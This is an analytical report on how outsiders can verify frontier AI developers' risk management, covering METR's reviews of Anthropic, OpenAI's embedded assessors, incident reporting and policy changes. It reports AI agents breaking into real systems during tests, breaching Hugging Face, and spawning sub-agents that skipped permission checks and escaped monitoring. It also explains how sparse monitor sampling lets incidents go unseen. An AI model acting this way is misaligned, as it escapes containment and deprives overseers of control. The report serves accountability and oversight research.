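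|---|---|---|
| Which mitigation addresses which risk, how well it works, and how much risk remains | The public | No strong reason |
| A jailbreak that still works | Government, vetted reviewers and developers with similar safeguards; the public after a repair | Anyone could use it |
| Questions and answers from weapons tests | Government weapons specialists and vetted reviewers | The answers could help someone make a weapon |
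| Attempts to steal a model's weights | Government and other developers' security teams | The details could expose weak points or warn the thieves |
| Computing power and training methods | Vetted reviewers and, where it needs them, government | Rivals could copy them |
| Gaps in the monitoring of internal models | Vetted reviewers and government | An attacker or a misaligned model could exploit them |

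Each audience has a weakness, so a developer that reports a serious problem to only one of them may find that nothing happens. Other developers can act quickly on a warning about a jailbreak, which may also work on their models, but they are the worst people to trust with training methods. Officials can sometimes order a company to act but may lack the expertise to see that they should, while reviewers usually have that expertise but no power to give orders.

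Reviewers also have to be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to spot mistakes.

### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can catch errors in a developer's argument and check the evidence behind it. Preparing for a review can also lead a developer to find problems itself. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, which staff found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They came across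 the set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR had not yet reviewed anything, but without the planned review Anthropic might not have gone back to the transcripts.

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Apollo points to the hacking of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than outsiders would have tested the model. Testing the finished model also shows little about the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitors cover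 every use.

For these reasons, several companies now let *embedded evaluators* work inside them. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most of METR's work on Anthropic has been narrower than this. METR reads all or part of an Anthropic risk assessment and publishes an opinion on whether the argument is sound.

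| What METR reviewed | What METR saw | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (review published October 2025) | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | METR agreed that the risk was low |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | The unredacted report and other material | Anthropic sent METR a revised report, and METR reviewed both versions |
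| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | Additional non-public material | METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |
| August 2026 risk report, section on misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions |
| August 2026 risk report, section on automated research (November 2026) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR agreed that the risk was low but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

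METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its Opus 4.6 review (2026) examined whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The February risk report covered a different danger, that a model could automate research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because its models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show much. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and limited choice of answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

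The sample size alone is a serious limitation. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a job, as many as 17 percent of all employees could still believe that it can (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Those 17 percent might be the people who are best at using the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This error barely changes the arithmetic, but a reader of the published summary could not have found it.

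METR's other main objection, which a larger survey would not have resolved, was to the threat model. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation of research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before then, which could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's finding that Anthropic reached a reasonable conclusion by a weak argument is more useful to readers than its agreement alone, because the same kind of argument could give the wrong answer about a stronger model.

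METR did not examine whether Anthropic was justified in withholding some of its evidence from the public. So even with an outside reviewer, Anthropic alone judged how much secrecy it needed.

The October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call "relatively lightweight", covered the eight claims about misaligned models described earlier. The reviewers had only Anthropic's document, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but could not check whether it described the underlying tests correctly. Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR made mostly minor wording changes after hearing from the company.

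METR had much better access for the November review, which affected what it could find. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra later went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

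### The public and private accounts

METR could reach its view about the threshold because it had read both the public and private versions of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From other numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

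Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. A reader who knew that the estimate was just below 2, and quite uncertain, would have realised that the models might already be over the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Those words seem unlikely to have helped a rival or an attacker, so none of the usual reasons for secrecy seems to justify leaving them out.

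### Inside Anthropic

Along with this review, METR published its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI, rather than starting from claims the company had made. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

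METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with substantial uncertainty.

Test scores for unreleased models affected this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much less likely. Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the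 same timeline as public ones.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it, and the experiment may still fail. METR had applied the same standard to Anthropic's survey earlier in the year.

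METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included analysis of possible bottlenecks. The absence of that analysis is a large loss, because bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration continues.

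Readers can check only part of the remaining case. METR's main published measure, which combines scores from many tests, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Readers who rely only on the published scores therefore can't rule out that progress has barely sped up. METR's more confident conclusion depends on evidence the public can't see, which METR admitted leaves readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

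Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own work.

### The terms that decide what a review is worth

Reviews that reach the same verdict can deserve very different levels of trust, so a reader should look first at what access the reviewers had. METR could not have found the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates from the public report alone. But access inside a company also has limits. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests during the eleven-week assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

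Who chooses the questions also matters. A reviewer hired to check one section of a report may have no reason to mention a danger the report leaves out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This produces clear answers and suits claims that connect a mitigation to a risk, such as a claim that monitors would catch a model trying to sabotage its successor. But if the developer writes all the claims, it also decides what the evaluators examine, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

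A reviewer that needs a company's money has a reason to please that company. METR is funded by donations, and it does not accept payment from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies give it large amounts of free computing, which it needs for reviews and other research. A developer that disliked METR's findings could stop providing this or refuse access next time, so METR can still depend on a company without taking its money. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

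A veto can distort the public record even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who knows the company could block a report may soften it to get it published. If the company does block a report, outsiders may never learn that it existed, so the published reviews will look more favourable than the full set of reviews.

Anthropic gave up this power for its embedded evaluators. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In the earlier eleven-week assessment, Anthropic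 could redact anything not already public. If the new redaction right is narrower, the next report should contain more of the evidence.

A reviewer's right to disclose redactions is almost as valuable as the right to publish. If METR had not been allowed to mention the redactions in November, readers would have seen little support for a strong conclusion and might have dismissed it. When a reviewer has this right, readers also learn something from a statement that there were no important redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

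Even a reviewer with excellent terms may publish too late. METR's opinion on the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months. A warning about a threshold is much less useful if the company has already built the next model.

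### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR's team at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
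| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

All four subjects are relevant to whether OpenAI's mitigations work. Apollo Research, for instance, will test the claim that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. If that claim is false, monitoring a model's written reasoning protects OpenAI much less than its safety cases assume. METR has already tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again.

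Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a good rule because readers can learn from a refusal even when the reason for it is confidential.

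Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. This restriction is serious because outsiders can test released models themselves, at least to some extent, so they need a reviewer most for the models they can't reach. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public will not know what the committee read.

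Apollo Research also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over uncomfortable facts that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this kind of openness about the conditions Apollo Research works under as an essential part of the agreement.

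Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. That work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it would not count as an outside check on the company's claims.

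On paper, Anthropic's arrangement is stronger because its evaluators have broader access. OpenAI has spread the work among more organisations, so one reviewer's blind spot is less likely to affect all of it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, and its terms will show whether OpenAI is moving closer to Altman's pledge.

### Testing by government institutes

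Government institutes don't depend on donations or on a developer's goodwill for their budgets. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which private reviewers usually can't see. Britain's AI Security Institute has already published a finding that was awkward for a developer. According to Anthropic, the institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it disclosed the incident even though the incident also raised questions about its own precautions.

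But in the United States, government testing is voluntary, so a company can withdraw from it. Officials may also hesitate to criticise a company that is investing heavily in the country or supplying its armed forces. And an institute that finds a dangerous weakness may tell only the developer and other officials, which may be the right decision but leaves the public no better informed.

Private reviewers and government institutes are not entirely separate. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. This makes METR less dependent on any one source of money, but it also means that when METR and one of these bodies agree, their judgments are not fully independent.

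### Trusting a reviewer instead of a company

If most of the evidence is secret, readers have to trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably not allow this.

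Gyges also objects to the comparison Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic announced that METR's team could publish without a veto, which answers part of the criticism. But being able to publish doesn't let METR make Anthropic do anything, and two and a half people can examine only a small part of what goes on in a large company.

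Still, trusting METR is different from trusting Anthropic, because METR doesn't earn more when Anthropic releases a model and has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and wording. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI development, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A conclusion that Anthropic's leaders strongly disputed would be a harder test of METR's independence.

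A favourable review should be more reassuring if the reviewer was likely to find a problem if there was one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model's risk is higher than its developer can justify, and that the developer would still call the risk acceptable in 80 percent of those cases. Suppose also that the developer and the reviewer always approve a model whose risk is acceptable. If the developer calls the risk acceptable, that chance falls to about 17 percent. If a reviewer with good access, who would miss the problem 30 percent of the time, then agrees, it falls to about 6 percent. If the reviewer sees only what the developer has selected and would miss the problem 90 percent of the time, agreement lowers it only to about 15 percent. This shows why a review based only on a developer's own report adds so little.

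Readers would have to trust the reviewer less if more people could check its work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access. Where tests have to stay secret, a developer could give the unredacted report to someone with the power to act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted report to OpenAI's safety committee, although that committee belongs to the foundation behind the company. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see METR's full report on Anthropic.

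A developer could also let a second reviewer, with different funders and personal ties, examine the same files. This would be especially useful for the November assessment, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the second reviewer estimated the speedup at 1.3 instead of 2, the public would learn how much METR's estimate depended on its own judgement, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any trade secrets.

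## How can outsiders tell whether the stated risk management is practised?

Outsiders can compare a developer's documents with one another and with later events, since they can't watch its staff at work. They can also check whether the developer ever gives anything up for safety, when it publishes documents and changes its rules, and what its employees say. In 2026, these checks revealed real safety measures at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with safeguards that protected much less than the companies believed.

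| Check | Evidence that the developer practises what it publishes | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Compare successive documents | It corrects earlier claims and explains what changed | Promises or warnings disappear without explanation |
| Compare documents with incidents | A safeguard worked as described, or the developer repaired it after a failure | A safeguard was missing, and nobody noticed until there was damage |
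| Look for costly decisions | A safety finding delays a model | Safety findings never change a schedule |
| Look at timing | Rules change well before a model puts them to the test | Rules loosen just as a model is about to reach them |
| Listen to staff | Employees report problems and can point to what changed | People responsible for safety leave and describe specific failures |

A developer that reports no incidents may be careful, or it may not be looking for them. One that often corrects its documents may be honest about its mistakes, careless in making them, or both. Outsiders therefore learn most when they can apply several checks to the same safeguard.

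### Eleven months without weapons classifiers

The gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers is the best case for checking this, because Anthropic wrote about the same safeguard before, during and after the failure. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would vet partners whose work required looser safeguards, and that this vetting would compensate for loosening them. The plan was not binding, but in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the mitigations it already had. It rated the risk from novices with known weapons "very low but not negligible".

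By February, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had been off for about nine months on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the classifiers are meant to stop. A reader that month would have concluded that the classifiers covered nearly everyone who used the stronger models, and that Anthropic had checked the exceptions.

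An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), adds that the February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so even a careful reader would have had no particular reason to ask about them. Anthropic found the gap only in April, which suggests that its February statement was an honest mistake.

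The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and from recording what they would have flagged, which left reviewers with no flags to examine. Anthropic's 2024 plan had described four layers of protection, including access controls, live classifiers and later monitoring. The classifiers and the monitoring looked independent in the plan, but for these contractors both depended on the same setting, and the vetting was often too weak to make up for their failure.

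Because the flags were missing, staff could find dangerous conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. How Anthropic discovered the gap therefore matters. If a routine coverage check found it, that would suggest the company has a process that might catch the next gap, even if it was very slow this time. That would be much more reassuring than a chance discovery during another investigation.

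Another investigation that month concerned contractors at some of Anthropic's data vendors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, according to a security blog's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it. Both problems involved the same kind of worker, so investigating one could have exposed the other, but the timing of the investigations doesn't prove that it did.

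### What the later review could show

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had written on the platforms during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Anthropic attributed another 378 to deliberate red-teaming and found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62.

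This is fairly reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's transcripts would have looked like red-teaming. Sonnet 5 may also have missed people who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

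Anthropic also argues that an attacker would need weeks of repeated help rather than a few exchanges. The argument is reasonable but less reassuring here, because 133 million exchanges among 50,000 contractors average about 2,660 each. Most of the contractors were presumably doing their assigned work, but an attacker among them would have had plenty of time.

In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". A developer has little to gain from making a published rating less favourable to itself, so this is some evidence that Anthropic adjusts its ratings to fit the facts. However, neither rating has a number attached, and changing a rating doesn't itself reduce the risk. Anthropic now runs the classifiers on this traffic, which is better evidence that it practises risk management. A regular test of whether the classifiers are running would be better still.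 For instance, Anthropic could send a harmless request that the classifiers should block, do this through every channel each day, and publish how often one gets through.

### Does the admission count for or against Anthropic?

The gap counts against Anthropic's risk management, but disclosing it is evidence of the company's honesty. thezvi's view after reading the August report was "moderately positive", provided that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

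There is some reason to worry that a developer's report may be incomplete or too reassuring. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it whether the company's report was honest. According to Darth Sahara, the model judged the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Readers therefore know that the account has a gap, but they can't judge how serious it is.

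Several other failures in the report resemble this one. Anthropic had meant to exclude from its training data a set of transcripts in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. The filters were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In another case, an employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended job on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and were outside Anthropic's monitoring.

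In all of these cases, Anthropic had designed a safeguard that was not running where it was needed. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the company is better at building safeguards than at confirming they are running. Anthropic seems to agree, at least in part, since it wrote that the discovery about the contractors made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

A rival with similar products and similar haste would not deserve more trust for disclosing none of this, since it might have no such gaps, might not have looked for them, or might have found them and kept quiet. If readers punish only the companies that admit failures, companies will admit fewer of them. It is fairer to count the failure as evidence against the company's safeguards, give the company credit for disclosing it, and check the next report for failures of the same kind.

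### Incidents as tests of earlier claims

An incident can test a developer's claim only if the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic made such a claim in August, when it argued that a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts and that monitoring would probably detect at least one. Anthropic also published how much of its internal traffic it monitored.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that one monitor reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take in common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

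If such an incident produced 100 outputs, a random sample of 0.2 percent would have about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). The incident would have to produce about 1,500 outputs for that chance to reach 95 percent, and the monitor would still have to recognise a sampled output as part of an incident. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because Anthropic assumes many attempts over a long period. But a reader who saw only the claim would probably think that a much larger share of outputs was monitored.

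The unmonitored agents are a harder case for Anthropic. Staff found out about one of them because it deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on the sensitive computers.

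Anthropic's response to the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests is more encouraging. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused evaluations while it added protections, including a classifier that detects escape attempts as they happen. From outside, this looks like a good response because the company identified the assumption that failed, stopped the activity, and described a change that others could later test.

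Outsiders sometimes find a problem before the developer does. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had removed the models' normal safeguards, so the results provide little evidence about the safeguards on the public versions.

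### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the year's most important incident for judging whether stated risk management is practised. It showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its models during research, before any customer was involved. Much of a system card concerns the finished product, so its readers would have learned little about how well the company handled this risk.

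OpenAI acknowledged the problem, investigated it, and in late August announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring. It then gave outside researchers access to information about the attack. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.) As his title suggests, the incident looked worse after the outsiders' work, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's first account.

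OpenAI's voluntary disclosure also prompted the July search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models. Without that disclosure, the transcripts recording them might still be unread.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, largely by injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in at a software company can show that a leading developer's containment doesn't work and still fall outside the definition.

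OpenAI notified the authorities in the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of what developers learned with the rest of the industry. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government testers, rather than through the reporting laws.

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible for an action. They would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out and share the lessons with other companies. Governments would try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which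 protect a company from some consequences if it reports early and candidly.

The requirement to preserve data may be the most useful one for judging whether a developer practises its stated risk management. Anthropic had transcripts to search after the contractor gap, but it had no monitoring record after the jobs were deleted, so even an investigator with full legal powers could not establish what the agent was trying to do.

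Agents probably attempt small violations often, so if developers had to report near misses, officials could receive thousands of minor reports and overlook the serious ones. The definition of a near miss would have to distinguish a model that tried a forbidden command and failed from one that left its test environment and happened to do no damage. A safe harbor for companies that report is also hard to design, because a company that neglected an obvious precaution shouldn't escape responsibility just by reporting first. Even so, aviation has learned a great deal from events in which nobody was hurt, and an AI developer that can report only disasters will have little to report until one happens.

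### Decisions that cost something

A developer that pauses training keeps paying for staff and computers while its rivals carry on. A company that cared little about safety would be less willing to do this, so a pause is better evidence of concern for safety than a promise is.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described the resulting changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026).

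This is evidence that OpenAI will interrupt its main work for safety. But OpenAI paused in September because containment had failed again, less than a month after it announced changes in response to the Hugging Face breach. Either some of those changes were not yet in place or they didn't work well enough. Outsiders would also learn more from the pause if OpenAI had published in advance what it would need to see before resuming. Without that, they can't tell whether the pause lasted eleven days because it took that long to make training safe or because the company wasn't prepared to wait longer.

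Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). To improve security and alignment, the company postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

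Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. One likely reason is that researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits, and then make up much of the lost time.

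So the delay is much better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than it is a way to reduce risk. It could still do more good than the forecast implies, because the forecast concerns only dates, and Anthropic could use the six weeks to prepare better protections for the model before training it. Readers can check in January whether it did. If Anthropic publishes a list of completed improvements when it starts training, the delay had a purpose. If it starts on schedule and publishes nothing about what changed, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether the computers or the data weren't ready in November.

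Less visible decisions can be just as informative. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos 5 from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5, the more restricted version of the same model, were ready. While training the two, it also found a bug that was teaching the model both to behave badly and to report bad behaviour. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data. thezvi approved of the restart but disliked Anthropic calling it "an abundance of caution", because he thinks restarting should be the obvious choice.

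Nobody outside Anthropic would have known if it had kept the affected model, so the restart was probably not for show. But the only evidence for the restart comes from Anthropic.

### Rules that change as a model approaches them

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, often with a marked-up version that shows every edit. Reviewing these changes is one of the easiest checks an outsider can make, but it would be much harder if a company quietly replaced its old documents. Several of the logged changes came at convenient times for Anthropic.

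| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests due every six months instead of every three | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
| May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the thefts its security standard must prevent | Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time |
| February 2026 | Version 3 drops the promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out a threshold for automated research |
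| April 2026 | "Doubling" progress defined as faster gains in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Four months later, Anthropic judged that a new model was below it, with some uncertainty |

Much of this has an innocent explanation, because people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, and it voluntarily disclosed that it had missed the deadline. The April change also removed a real ambiguity. Employees can become far more productive without AI progress speeding up by the same amount, so the two readings could give different answers about the same model.

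Still, every change except the April one made the policy easier to comply with or narrowed what it covers, and even the April one ruled out a reading under which a model might have crossed the threshold sooner. A company can reduce suspicion by applying both the old rule and the new one to the model it already has and publishing the results. The timing of the change hardly matters if the model passes both, but if it passes only the new one, readers know what the change allowed.

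thezvi has stopped reading such rules literally. He expects Anthropic and other leading companies to alter or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but also to treat a plainly dangerous model as over the line even if it technically isn't. This may be an accurate description of how they behave. It also means that an outsider who wants to predict what a company will do has to judge its leaders as well as its policy.

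Outsiders should check whether new oversight powers are used, as well as whether new rules are followed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports. The trust had not requested one when the August report came out, so this power was not yet a safeguard in practice.

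### Late documents and alleged breaches

A system card is most useful before people start relying on the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. When a card is late, outsiders can't tell whether the company finished its tests late or was only slow to write them up. A company under pressure to release a model is also under pressure to hurry its tests.

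*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online post, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Under Anthropic's policy, when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. This can be in a system card or elsewhere. The post argues that Anthropic had, by its own account, publicly deployed Mythos, and so was required to publish this discussion.

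To judge the complaint, a reader would have to decide whether a release to selected organisations counts as public, and whether Anthropic's other documents provided what was required. Anthropic's April report on the risk from Mythos Preview dealt with misalignment, while its February risk report also covered weapons and automated research. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to updates between risk reports. The clearer rule can't be used to settle this complaint, but it will make future ones easier to settle.

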